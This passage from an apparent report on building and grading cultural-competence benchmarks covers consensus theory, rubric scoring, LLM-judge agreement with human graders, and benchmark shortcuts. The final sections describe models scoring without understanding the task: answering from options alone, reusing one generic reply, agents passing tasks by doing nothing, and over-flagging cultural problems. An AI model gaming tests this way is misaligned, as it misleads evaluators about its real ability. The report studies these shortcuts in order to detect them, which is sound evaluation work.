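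Branco and colleagues reject survey matching altogether. They argue that people can share a culture whatever their class or education, as lovers of the Portuguese music *fado* do. They also argue that survey matching implies a model can be at its best in only one culture. The second objection applies to a model with one fixed pattern of answers, but a model can change its answers when a prompt names a country.

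### Working out the key from people's agreement

Counting votes gives everyone equal weight, though some people know a custom better than others. Anthropologists have the same problem when informants disagree and nobody has an answer key. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed cultural consensus theory as a solution. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares it to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it.

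The idea is that people who know the answers will agree with each other more often than people who are guessing. Romney and colleagues define a person's competence, $D$, as the probability of knowing the answer to a question. Someone who doesn't know picks one of the $L$ options at random. Two people, $i$ and $j$, therefore give the same answer with probability:

$$M_{ij} = D_iD_j + \frac{1 - D_iD_j}{L}$$

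The first term covers questions that both people know. On the rest, at least one of them is guessing, and they agree by luck one time in $L$. Rearranging the formula gives the product of their competences from how often they agree:

$$D_iD_j = \frac{L M_{ij} - 1}{L - 1}$$

One pair of people gives only the product of their two competences, but three or more people provide enough pairs to estimate each person's competence. The method then works out the most likely answer key, giving more weight to the answers of more competent people. For example, if someone with a competence of 0.8 answers "true" and someone with a competence of 0.2 answers "false", there is an 86% chance that "true" is right.

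Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. The estimates of competence, which didn't use the real answers, correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The method also recovered the right answer to every question but one, where most of the students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* had the surname Burton. Because the method relies on agreement, it can't detect a mistake that most people share.

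In a smaller trial with four of the students, two gave the same answer to 34 of the 40 questions. The formula gives 0.70 as the product of these two students' competences, and the method estimated them individually at 0.90 and 0.76. Even with only four people, two of whom knew little, the method got 37 of the 40 answers right.

This makes small panels look attractive, but the theory assumes that people answer independently, that each person is equally competent on every question, and that one key applies to everyone. Romney and colleagues found that the method still works with some variation in difficulty. The single-key assumption matters more for cultural tests, because someone who follows a different custom looks the same as someone who doesn't know the custom.

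*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that consensus models can't be applied to a single question, and offers a model that also uses people's predictions of what others will answer. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* questions whether differences in estimated competence always reflect real differences in knowledge, so a designer should be careful about giving one panellist far more weight than another because of a few lucky matches.

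### Checking whether there is one key

If everyone shares an answer key, differences in competence should explain nearly all the agreement between people. Romney and colleagues test this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns, or factors, in a table of how much each pair of people agrees. The first factor should be several times as large as the second, and everyone should have a positive value on it. A negative value suggests someone systematically disagrees with the group, which guessing can't explain.

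They applied the test to interviews in Guatemala, in which people sorted 27 diseases in two ways. When 24 people sorted the diseases by whether they were contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, which is the pattern expected when people share an answer key. Everyone agreed, for example, that measles was contagious and arthritis wasn't.

In Guatemala, 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicines. The first two factors accounted for 23% and 20% of the variance, and 11 people had negative values, so the group had no shared answer key. The researchers then analyzed the other 12 separately, in case they shared their own beliefs, but they had no shared key either. An outsider might have written a quiz about these remedies and used the majority's answers as the key, even though the group had no common beliefs about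 them.

*Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (2016) describes a newer test of whether the estimated key and competences predict people's answers better than guessing would. Its result is easier to interpret than the relative size of two factors.

When no single answer key fits everyone, a designer can look for groups that each have their own key. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) extends the theory to such groups and to answers on an ordered scale, which would suit ratings of how appropriate a reply is. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* presents CCTpack, software for this kind of analysis. If older and younger Koreans turned out to have different keys, the designer could state the fan's age in the scenario, or leave it out and accept either group's answer. If no groups emerged,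 as with the hot and cold medicines, any single key would be arbitrary, but the designer could still ask the model to describe the disagreement.

### Models that exaggerate agreement

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used consensus theory to compare ten language models with people in ten countries on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They asked whether the models' consensus matched the people's, and whether the models agreed with each other more than people did.

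On religious values, the models' consensus answer matched the human one on every question in the five countries with more ethnic diversity and on 80% in the other five. But the models agreed with each other more than people did, and the first factor accounted for about 17 percentage points more of the variation among them. A test that compared only the consensus answers would have given the models high marks and missed how much they exaggerated the agreement among people. On science and technology, the models also agreed with each other more than people did, but their consensus matched the human one on fewer than half the questions.

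Part of the exaggeration may come from the choice of models. The 60 sets of model answers for each country came from ten models with six prompts each, and five of the ten models belonged to the Qwen family. Related models are likely to agree for reasons unrelated to culture, but consensus theory requires respondents to answer independently. Romney and colleagues also intended the theory for shared beliefs, not personal preferences, so it is a doubtful fit for survey questions about values or happiness. The results are better evidence that these models give similar answers than that they misunderstand particular countries.

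### The cost of dropping disputed questions

Test writers usually deal with disagreement by removing it, as Liu did with half of his situations and Branco and colleagues did through their guidelines. This makes the answer key easier to defend. But a rule that 70% of the panel must agree would remove the autograph question above, whose most popular reply got only 55% of the votes. The test would lose the ambiguity it was meant to study and go back towards testing factual knowledge.

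A rule like this doesn't protect minorities either. Suppose four of the 20 panellists came from a region with its own custom and chose the second reply, while the other 16 chose the first. Agreement would be 80%, so the question would stay and the regional custom would be marked wrong. If the panel had ten people from each region, the question would be dropped. The designers' choice of panellists would determine whether the test included the custom, excluded it or counted it as a mistake.

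Some disagreements only mean that the scenario left out a detail, as Sherman and colleagues found with their computer-security questions. To tell whether the others are real differences of opinion, a designer can ask the same people again a few weeks later and see whether they give the same answers. Those who change their answers were probably unsure. Romney and colleagues cite a study by the anthropologist James Boster, who asked Aguaruna people to identify varieties of manioc, a root crop, and later repeated the test. The people who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers across the two tests.

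The disputed questions that remain after these checks could form a separate part of the test. A model would earn credit for choosing any reply that a substantial group accepts, or for indicating that people disagree. Scoring this part separately would keep uncertainty about the answer key from affecting the other results.

### Who speaks for a culture

Many of the people who set or check these standards are young and university-educated. Students wrote the Portuguese questions, drafted the Slovene ones and provided the human scores for PILAPS. Kim and Lee tested the superstitions they studied on Koreans in their twenties. Students are easy for researchers to reach, but they may not know how to address a grandmother's friend or what to bring to a village funeral. They may also think a belief is outdated when their parents still take it seriously.

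No one is an expert on every part of a culture, so the best panel depends on the subject. Boster, for example, found that women knew more about manioc than men did. Romney and colleagues cite a study in which older women and healers agreed more about diseases than younger women and people who weren't healers. Consensus theory would therefore give the older women's answers more weight. That makes sense for a question about traditional remedies, but less sense for one about what a teenage fan would like to hear.

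Region and class raise similar problems. A reply that sounds friendly in one city may sound overfamiliar in another, and families with different incomes may disagree about whether a guest should refuse a gift before accepting it. People also take customs abroad and change them. The fan might have grown up in a Korean family in Los Angeles that treats the belief about red ink as a joke. Neither a panel in Seoul nor a panel of Korean Americans could speak for the other's community. Branco and colleagues require that anyone raised and educated in Portugal should know the answer, which also leaves out people who moved there as adults, however long ago.

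No panel of 20 can represent every group within a culture, so the designer should choose panelists who resemble the people in the scene and state who the panelists were. "Acceptable to 18 of 20 Koreans in their twenties living in Seoul" is a more modest claim than "correct in Korean culture", but readers can judge how far it applies.

A cross-cultural question needs at least two panels of judges. When Ximena speaks to Lin about the sugar skull, people from Chengdu can judge whether her words would comfort a guest like Lin, and people from Oaxaca can judge whether they would be decent to say beside the family altar. Pooling the two groups would violate the assumption that everyone shares one answer key, because the item depends on the groups seeing the skull differently.

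Averaging the two panels' judgements can also hide one panel's disapproval. Suppose Ximena offered to clear every skull off the altar, and 90% of the Chengdu panel approved but only 30% of the Oaxaca panel did. The average would be 60%, the same as for a reply that 60% of each panel accepted. Scoring each reply by its lower approval rate would give the first 30% and the second 60%, so comforting the guest would not make up for offending Ximena's family.

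## How should open answers be graded, and can a language model do it?

Ximena's question about what to say to Lin has many good answers, so a grader can't check a chatbot's reply against a single answer key. Graders can give the reply one overall mark, rate it on several scales, or judge whether it passes or fails each criterion on a list.

An overall mark is quick to give and lets a grader reward a good reply that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't show what a poor reply got wrong. When a language model is the judge, its overall marks can also vary for the same reply. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had such judges rate each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating for that response. Averaging several ratings reduces this noise but doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too generous.

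Separate scales, such as those for attitude, pragmatic fit and awareness of misalignment, show what went wrong, provided graders can keep them apart.

A list of criteria divides the judgement into smaller questions, which graders can answer more consistently. But it gives credit only for what its writer thought of. In the autograph scene, the criterion "offers another pen" would fail a signer who suggests a photo together instead. The broader criterion "gives the fan a keepsake without red ink" would accept both responses.

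### OpenAI's test of Indian culture

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test that uses such lists. It has 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The 261 experts who wrote and reviewed the questions include journalists, linguists, a Tamil poet and a chess grandmaster.

For each question, experts list what a good answer should include or avoid, and give each criterion points according to its importance. A language model then checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

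OpenAI tried each question on its strongest models at the time, GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and later some on GPT-5. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for later models to improve but distorts comparisons.

Suppose three equally good models each answer half of a pool of questions well, and their failures are unrelated. A designer keeps the questions that at least two of them fail, which is half the pool. Each of the three models will score 25% on those questions, while an equally good model that was not used in the selection will score 50%. Real models often fail on the same questions, which would make the gap smaller.

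OpenAI acknowledges that the filter could put its models at a disadvantage against those of other companies. It plans to use IndQA to track progress within a family of models instead, but the filter affects that comparison too. The filter used GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5 on all the questions, GPT-5 on only some, and no later models. A newer OpenAI model could therefore score higher than GPT-4o without being any better. The filter also raises the share of questions with faulty criteria, because a good answer to such a question looks like a failure.

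An IndQA score is therefore not the share of questions about India that a model can answer. It also doesn't show which Indian language a model knows best, because each language has different questions. Scores for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find. Indian developers mostly report other tests, and no single test has become standard. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Sarvam AI uses IndiVibe, BharatGen uses SANSKRITI and MILU, and the developers of Krutrim-2 use BharatBench.

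### Thirty-one questions in Saudi dialect

*Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) also uses lists of criteria, but with human graders. Native speakers wrote its 31 prompts in Saudi dialect, mostly about expressions that mislead people who take them literally. "May God whiten your face" is high praise and has nothing to do with skin. A phrase that looks like "blue the grocery" means "dash to the shop". In one prompt, a quarrel ends with the other person saying, roughly, "It'll turn out fine", and the user asks whether to feel relieved. In Saudi speech, a phrase that sounds like a good wish can be a veiled threat.

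Experts first agree on the right answer and split it into criteria that each test one thing. They do this before seeing any model's answer, so every model faces the same list. Graders then mark each criterion as a pass or a fail, and deduct points for errors that the model introduced, such as an invented origin for a phrase. The score for a prompt is:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i - \sum_j p_j e_j}{\sum_i w_i}$$

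Criterion $i$ is worth $w_i$ points, and $x_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Error $j$ subtracts $p_j$ points, and $e_j$ is 1 if the answer contains it and 0 if not. The score is negative when the deductions exceed the points awarded.

| Model | Average prompt score | Share of all points | Median prompt score | Prompts below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 53.1% | 52.9% | 58.3% | 2 |
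| GPT-5.6 | 52.6% | 54.3% | 61.5% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 | 50.7% | 51.5% | 54.2% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 43.0% | 55.2% | 4 |

Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues say the ranking is the same whether they average the prompt scores or add up all the points, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 swap places. The difference between these two models means little, because with only 31 prompts and such varied scores, each average has a standard error of about 3 to 6 points. Claude Opus 5 has the lowest average score but the third-highest median, because a few very bad answers pull its average down. All four companies have since released newer models.

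The most common error was "ambiguous framing" (37% of the total), which includes using the wrong level of formality and distorting a phrase's significance. Fabrication accounted for only 11%. Deciding whether an answer distorts a phrase takes more judgement than spotting an invented fact, and Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues have not yet measured how well graders agree. Penalties raise a similar problem because graders write them after reading the answers, and longer answers contain more to penalise.

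As with IndQA, the scores depend on how the researchers chose the questions. They tried each prompt on a model and rewrote or dropped any it answered perfectly.

### When good manners outweigh a false claim

The same formula works for Ximena's question. Here is an example rubric, or set of grading criteria, applied to two replies. In the first, Ximena says, "Sorry, I should have explained! It's a present for a friend, but I know that in China sugar is only for ghosts. Shall I put it away?" The claim about sugar is false. In the second, she says, "Shall I put that away for you? Come and help me with the candles."

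| Criterion | Points | Reply with the false claim | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the skull is a friendly gift | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Allows for Lin seeing it differently | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Offers to put it away | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sounds like a friend talking | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| States an invented custom as fact | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| **Total out of 10** | | **6** | **4** |

The reply with the false claim scores higher, although Ximena would be telling Lin something untrue about Lin's own country. It gains more points for warmth and tact than it loses for the false claim. A penalty of 7 points would reverse the order here, but a longer list of polite touches could reverse it again. The penalty must be at least as large as all the positive points combined to ensure that no reply with a false claim scores above zero.

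A simpler rule is to check accuracy first. A reply with a serious false claim scores 0, and the grader adds up the points for any other reply as usual. The plain reply still scores 4, and the other scores 0.

This rule would change the results Uzor and colleagues report for CAB-Igbo, where the linguist gave up to 2 points each for accuracy, richness, language and suitability. GPT-4o mini averaged 3.15 out of 8, but 96% of those points came from language and suitability. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 4.32, which looks only moderately better. If only fully accurate answers could score, GPT-4o mini's average would fall to at most 0.18 and Gemini's to at most about 2.1.

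Checking accuracy first can be too harsh if one wrong date earns an otherwise excellent answer a zero. A designer might instead reserve the zero for claims that could offend or mislead, and deduct a point or two for minor slips. Checking accuracy first also gives great power to whoever does the checking.

### A rubric that marked down suitable answers

A grader can apply a rubric exactly as written and still give an unfair mark. Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (2025) found examples in *Beyond the Rubric* when they tested Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that informs women in an underserved Mumbai community about sexual and reproductive health. They used HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, in which each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

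The chatbot answered 244 of the 330 selected single questions. The automated grader gave these answers consistently low scores, although local healthcare providers had rated several of them highly. Two native Hindi speakers, one with a background in public health, then studied the answers to find out why.

One question was whether the user can breastfeed in public and what the laws are. Myna Bolo replied that no Indian law forbids it and that people generally accept it, and suggested using a shawl for privacy. It lost marks because the rubric called for American legal protections and differences between countries. When asked what an IUD costs, it gave prices in rupees and said that government hospitals fit one for free, but the rubric called for prices in dollars and a mention of American insurance.

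In another question, a user typed "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" Myna Bolo answered as if 48 were the number of hours, while the rubric was written as if it were the woman's age. Both readings are defensible, but only an answer that used the rubric's reading could earn the points.

The main problem is that these questions don't specify where the user lives. The rubric often assumed the United States, and Myna Bolo assumed India, which was right for its users. For a chatbot with users worldwide, an answer that covered only India would be incomplete. Dey and colleagues propose keeping HealthBench but adding checks for particular regions and dates, so that locally valid answers get credit.

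Some of the low marks are easier to defend. A woman who gave birth two weeks ago writes that she cries every day and can't sleep, and asks for medicines or home remedies. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor. The rubric required the names of antidepressants, and Dey and colleagues reasonably object that a chatbot shouldn't recommend prescription drugs. Still, a doctor in Mumbai might also have wanted a more urgent reply.

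The two reviewers, who are co-authors of the study, don't report how many of the 244 answers the grader marked unfairly, so their examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The examples also show why it isn't enough to check that an automated grader agrees with people who use the same rubric. In the breastfeeding case, a person following the rubric would have taken off the same marks.

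### How to measure agreement between a person and a judge

Designers usually check an automated judge by having a person grade some of the same answers. They can compare the two sets of marks in several ways, and the results may differ sharply. Suppose a person gives six answers marks of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, while the judge gives them 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2.

Exact agreement is the share of replies with identical marks, here two out of six, or 33%.

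Rank correlation measures only whether both graders put the replies in the same order. Here it is 1, a perfect score, because both place the same four replies above the same two.

Weighted kappa allows for chance agreement, as ordinary kappa does, but also takes account of the size of each disagreement. In this example, a difference of one point counts as half a disagreement and a difference of two points as a full one. The average disagreement, $D_o$, is then 1/3. If the judge had given the same marks to the replies in random order, the expected disagreement, $D_e$, would be 5/9. Weighted kappa is:

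$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} = 1 - \frac{1/3}{5/9} = 0.4$$

A value of 0 would mean no better than chance.

Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the answers of the seven other models in CAB-Igbo, which gave them 1,238 pairs of marks to compare, each with one mark from Gemini and one from the linguist. They left out Gemini's own answers so that it couldn't favour itself.

| Quality | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Linguist's average | Judge's average |
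|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 0.112 | 0.276 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Richness | 59.9% | 0.100 | 0.240 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Language | 90.9% | 0.833 | 0.885 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Pragmatic proficiency | 22.1% | 0.261 | 0.883 | 0.77 | 1.56 |

Only the marks for language agree well on every measure. For accuracy, Gemini gave exactly the same mark as the linguist on 60% of answers, which is low given that the linguist gave at least 94% of these answers a 0. A program that gave every answer a 0 would have matched the linguist at least 94% of the time, but its kappa would have been 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also warns against relying on raw agreement when one mark is much more common than the others. It found particularly weak agreement between automated judges on cultural sensitivity.

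The marks for pragmatic proficiency resemble those in the example with six replies. The judge and the linguist ranked the answers similarly, but the judge's marks were 0.8 points higher on average. If the judge merely marked every answer too high by about the same amount, a designer could still use its marks to rank models, or subtract that amount to correct them.

But the high rank correlation may have little to do with pragmatics. Every model's average score from the judge for pragmatic proficiency is close to its average for language, and the linguist's marks tracked language too. Some of the smaller models produced gibberish in Igbo, and both graders gave such answers low marks for everything, so they could rank the answers similarly just by telling fluent text from broken text. The judge gave all 177 of GPT-4o mini's answers full marks for pragmatic proficiency, and subtracting a fixed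 amount from every score can't show which answers suited the situation better.

Gemini's leniency on accuracy isn't surprising, since the linguist had marked down most of Gemini's own explanations too. A judge with such gaps in its knowledge can't reliably check facts unless someone gives it the right answers.

The linguist graded alone and strictly, which may also explain some of the disagreement. Another Igbo expert might have given marks closer to the judge's. The study is therefore good evidence that the judge and the linguist disagreed about accuracy, but weaker evidence of how often the judge was wrong.

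### Improving a judge by revising its instructions

Kim and Lee had more success with GPT-4 Turbo, which graded answers to their questions about Korean superstitions on a scale from −1 to 2. They compared its marks with human marks on a random sample of answers, studied the disagreements, rewrote the grading instructions and tried again on another sample. On the trap questions, exact agreement rose from 65% (26 of 40) to 77.5% (31 of 40) and then 90% (27 of 30).

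One of the corrected errors concerned a ring engraved with the number 4, which is unlucky in Korea. A model suggested adding a birthstone without mentioning the superstition. The judge counted the birthstone as an attempt to soften the bad luck and awarded a point, so Kim and Lee made the definition of a score of 0 more precise.

On interpretation questions, agreement rose from 62.5% to a reported 88.3%, although the table gives the last figure as 26 of 30, or 86.7%. The discrepancy is small, but the small sample makes the estimates imprecise. Even the 90% agreement on trap questions is compatible with a true rate between about 74% and 97%. Kim and Lee also don't report kappa, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from answers that were easy to score as zero.

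The judge also had an easier task than in CAB-Igbo. It mainly had to check whether an answer mentioned one particular superstition and described it correctly, while the CAB-Igbo judge had to assess whether a whole explanation of a custom was accurate and suitable. This is a good reason to give judges narrow, specific criteria, though the Indian health study shows that such criteria can be wrong.

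### Lenient in one test, strict in another

Automated judges don't err in a consistent direction. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave language-tutoring answers higher marks than GPT-5.2 did. In *The Culture Within* (2026), people said that answers followed a documented cultural norm 59% of the time, and two automated judges said so about 49% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.72 between people and judges. A designer therefore can't correct another judge's marks by subtracting Gemini's error in CAB-Igbo.

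Language model judges do best when there is a definite answer to check. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which tests riddles from many communities, judges and people agreed on whether an answer was right with a kappa of about 0.8, close to the kappa between two people. It ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people. When rating the quality of answers to cultural questions, the judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other. On two rubrics that were more subjective, that figure fell to 58% and 66%.

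Subjective marking is difficult partly because people disagree too. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities rated how well AI-generated stories fitted their culture. Agreement was 0.81 among the Hausa raters but only 0.33 among the Xichangana raters, where 1 is perfect agreement. The amaXhosa raters agreed moderately well with each other, yet no automated judge's scores followed theirs closely enough to rule out chance. Human disagreement alone therefore doesn't explain the judges' failures.

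*JuICE* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence about what judges miss. Forty-four native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in 1,050 long answers, including stories, ideas and practical advice. One story set in Indonesia mentions jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. In another example, a character in Bangladesh sits in a coffee shop, though a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Both details are possible, so a fact-checker might let them pass.

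Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged contained one. The six best judges found 38% to 69% of factual errors about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of the places where an answer left out essential cultural context. Giving another model, Gemma 4, definitions and examples of each kind of error raised the share of errors it found from 34% to 39%, but also led to more false alarms.

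These figures probably make the judges look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers counted an error only if every person who checked it agreed, so some of the "false alarms" may be debatable cases. A fresh native speaker would also miss some of the errors. Still, the judges' weakest point is a serious problem for Ximena's question, because the most likely fault in an answer is leaving out what the skull might mean to Lin.

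Using two model judges and sending only the answers they disagree on to people can save labour. *CulturalRiddles* supports this approach, since human graders also disagreed more often about those answers. But two judges can make the same mistake. In that study, both accepted 9% of the answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 7% of those by GPT-5.5. People should therefore also check a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree, especially those from the strongest models.

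### When more than one mark is defensible

All these comparisons treat the human mark as correct. But if Ximena tells Lin "No problem! Come and help me light the candles", the same reader could reasonably call the reply tactful or oblivious. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases where one person finds more than one rating reasonable. Most studies make raters choose one anyway, which hides important differences.

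Suppose two panels of 100 people judge whether the reply about the candles is suitable, with these invented results:

| What panellists think | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "suitable" is reasonable | 60 | 20 |
| Only "unsuitable" is reasonable | 40 | 0 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 80 |

If panellists have to choose and the undecided split evenly, both panels will vote 60 to 40 for "suitable", even though 40 people reject the reply in Panel 1 and nobody does in Panel 2. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish these situations unless the instructions specify what raters should do when two ratings seem right. Adding a "maybe" option for those raters would be enough to distinguish them.

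Alternatively, raters can tick every rating they consider reasonable, and the judge can do the same over repeated runs. The designer then compares how often people and the judge ticked each option. In Panel 2, 100% of people would tick "suitable" and 80% "unsuitable". If a judge ticked them 90% and 70% of the time, the squared differences would add up to a small error:

$$(1.0 - 0.9)^2 + (0.8 - 0.7)^2 = 0.02$$

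A judge that only ever ticked "suitable" would have an error of 0.64, although it always sided with the majority.

Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. Choosing the judge that agreed most with forced choices, where human raters must pick a single answer, could yield one that performed 30% worse than the judge their method picked. In a later version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, with nine models, the figure is 31%. On toxicity, the best judge ranked second worst when models were compared by their agreement with forced choices.

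However, these results depend on a simulation. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often those people would also have accepted another rating, and they tried a range of assumptions. None of the tasks involved cultural advice. The results show how badly the usual check can fail, but they don't establish how often it fails.

Ticking every reasonable rating takes more thought than choosing one, but a designer needn't ask people to do it for every answer. Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of rating for 100 answers, and using them to adjust the ratings of the rest, worked almost as well as asking for it every time. For Ximena's question, the panels from Oaxaca and Chengdu would each need to give both kinds of rating for 100 answers.

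## Can a model score well without understanding?

Careful grading doesn't help if the test contains a shortcut. When the politest option is always right, a model can pick it regardless of what a sugar skull means to Lin. A designer can expose most shortcuts by changing one part of the test and comparing the scores.

### Answering without the scenario

Psychologists have studied this problem in the situational judgement tests that employers use. *How “Situational” Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?* (Krumm, Lievens and colleagues, 2015) tested 436 students and employees on a commercial teamwork test of 35 questions with four options each. About half saw only the options, without the descriptions of the situations. They averaged 17.67 correct answers, compared with 20.64 for those who read the full questions. Guessing would give 8.75 on average, so the advantage over guessing was still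 three quarters as large without the descriptions.

For 25 of the 35 questions, removing the situation made no significant difference after a correction for testing many questions at once. Without the correction, the number was 16. A non-significant difference can still be real, so both numbers probably overstate how many situations were irrelevant.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 552 pilots and 30 questions about flying, teamwork and honesty, and the average score fell from 19.68 to 16.52. In one honesty question, a colleague in a clothes shop hands a new employee a scarf to steal. One option is to take it and "keep your mouth shut", and another is to say politely that you don't need any more scarves. A reader who hasn't seen the story can still tell which option sounds more honest.

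Forty other people thought aloud while answering the teamwork test with its situations removed. They mostly compared the options with each other or asked whether an action is generally good for a team. According to *Taking the Situation in Situational Judgment Tests Seriously*, a project report from DFG, Germany's main research funder, two researchers responded to these findings by proposing that such tests measure general knowledge of a field. An employer may accept that, but it is a bigger problem for a cultural test, because "be kind and don't insist" is good advice almost anywhere, and choosing it shows no knowledge of Oaxaca or Chengdu.

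Language models can do the same thing. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three general-knowledge tests. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a school science test. Some of the reasoning was shallow. One question asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and a model chose the car engine because the other objects belonged in a kitchen. This shortcut no longer worked when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

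More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model tried to work out the question and answered a science item correctly, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question isn't always a flaw, since inferring the question takes skill. But in a cultural item, such success still means the model didn't need the scene.

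A designer can also remove one detail from a question, such as the country. *The Culture Within* does this with 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries, each with two options. Three models chose the documented local behaviour 70% to 78% of the time before they were told the country, and 76% to 87% afterwards. Naming the country helped about twice as much or more when the models wrote their own advice, so the two-option format had greatly understated how much the country mattered.

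Some tests are hard to score well on without the information the questions depend on. In *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of social norms in video scenes, most models did no better than guessing when given no information about the scene. o3-mini chose the right action 16.8% of the time without this information and 45.7% of the time with it.

One remedy is to use the same options with two scenes. In the five-option festival question, the best reply offers to take the skull away. In a second scene, Lin laughs, photographs the skull and says she is too full from lunch to eat it. Now the best reply tells her nobody has to eat right now and offers to wrap the skull for later. A model that always picks the same option can get only one of the two questions right.

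Another remedy is to ask about the scene directly. *Putting judging situations into situational judgment tests* (2015), which reports four studies using intercultural scenes, proposes scoring how people interpret a situation as well as which response they prefer.

### One reply for every question

Free-text questions have no answer options to exploit, but a model can learn one reply that suits nearly all of them, such as "Could you tell me what this means in your culture?" This reply would be respectful to Lin and would imply that she may see the skull differently. A lenient grader could give it four or five of the six points for attitude, fit and awareness, even though it mentions neither the skull nor Lin's name.

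To find out how much such a reply is worth, a designer can submit it to every item and publish the score as a floor. Suppose it averages 4 points out of 6, and a model averages 4.5. The model's raw score of 75% looks good, but it has covered only a quarter of the distance between the floor and full marks:

$$\frac{4.5 - 4}{6 - 4} = 0.25$$

AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, can pass some test tasks by doing nothing. τ-bench tests agents on customer service for an airline or a shop. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. In some tasks the right decision is to refuse a refund, which leaves the records unchanged, just as doing nothing does. Separately, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty response satisfied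 5 of the 115 shop tasks.

Scoring rules can lower the score a model can get without understanding. Kim and Lee's scale for Korean superstitions gives a vague warning half marks. The open-ended version of *CultureForest* gives a point for following a norm, subtracts a point for breaking it, and subtracts half a point for avoiding the issue, with smaller amounts for less strict norms. On its final scale of −100 to 100, a reply that avoided every norm would score −50. However, this rule can also penalise a reply that asks a sensible question.

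Asking is the best reply when only the other person knows the answer and the answer would change what to do. If Ximena can't tell whether Lin looks upset because of the skull or because of bad news from home, she should ask. Asking evades the question when the user wants information the model should have, such as what a skull might mean to a Chinese guest.

A grader can recognise an evasive question by checking whether it would fit another item unchanged. "What does this mean in your culture?" would fit items about red ink, seaweed soup or a butterfly. "Was it seeing your name on it?" fits only the item about Lin's skull, and asking it requires noticing the likely problem. A rubric can give more credit for the specific question.

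*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people doing a task together seldom asked about ambiguous language, and that much of the ambiguity seemed to be a deliberate way to save effort. When they did ask, they usually acted first and then checked whether they had done the right thing. Ximena could do the same by moving the skull aside and asking, "Is that better?"

Many models have asked too few clarifying questions, rather than relying on a stock one. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One asked for the "flower of the dead" in Spanish, which could mean a translation of the phrase or the flower that symbolises the dead. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude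 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may ask more. Developers have good reason to train models to ask, but a test that rewards any clarifying question could teach models to ask the same one every time.

### Seeing a cultural problem everywhere

A model can also do well on trap items by warning about culture in every answer. To catch this, a designer needs control items, which closely match the trap items but contain no cultural problem. One example is the scene in which Lin happily photographs her skull. For the red-ink superstition, a control could have a Korean friend underline a shopping list in red, since the belief is about names.

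Suppose two models answer equal numbers of trap and control items:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trap items flagged as a problem | 80% | 70% |
| Control items flagged as a problem | 60% | 10% |
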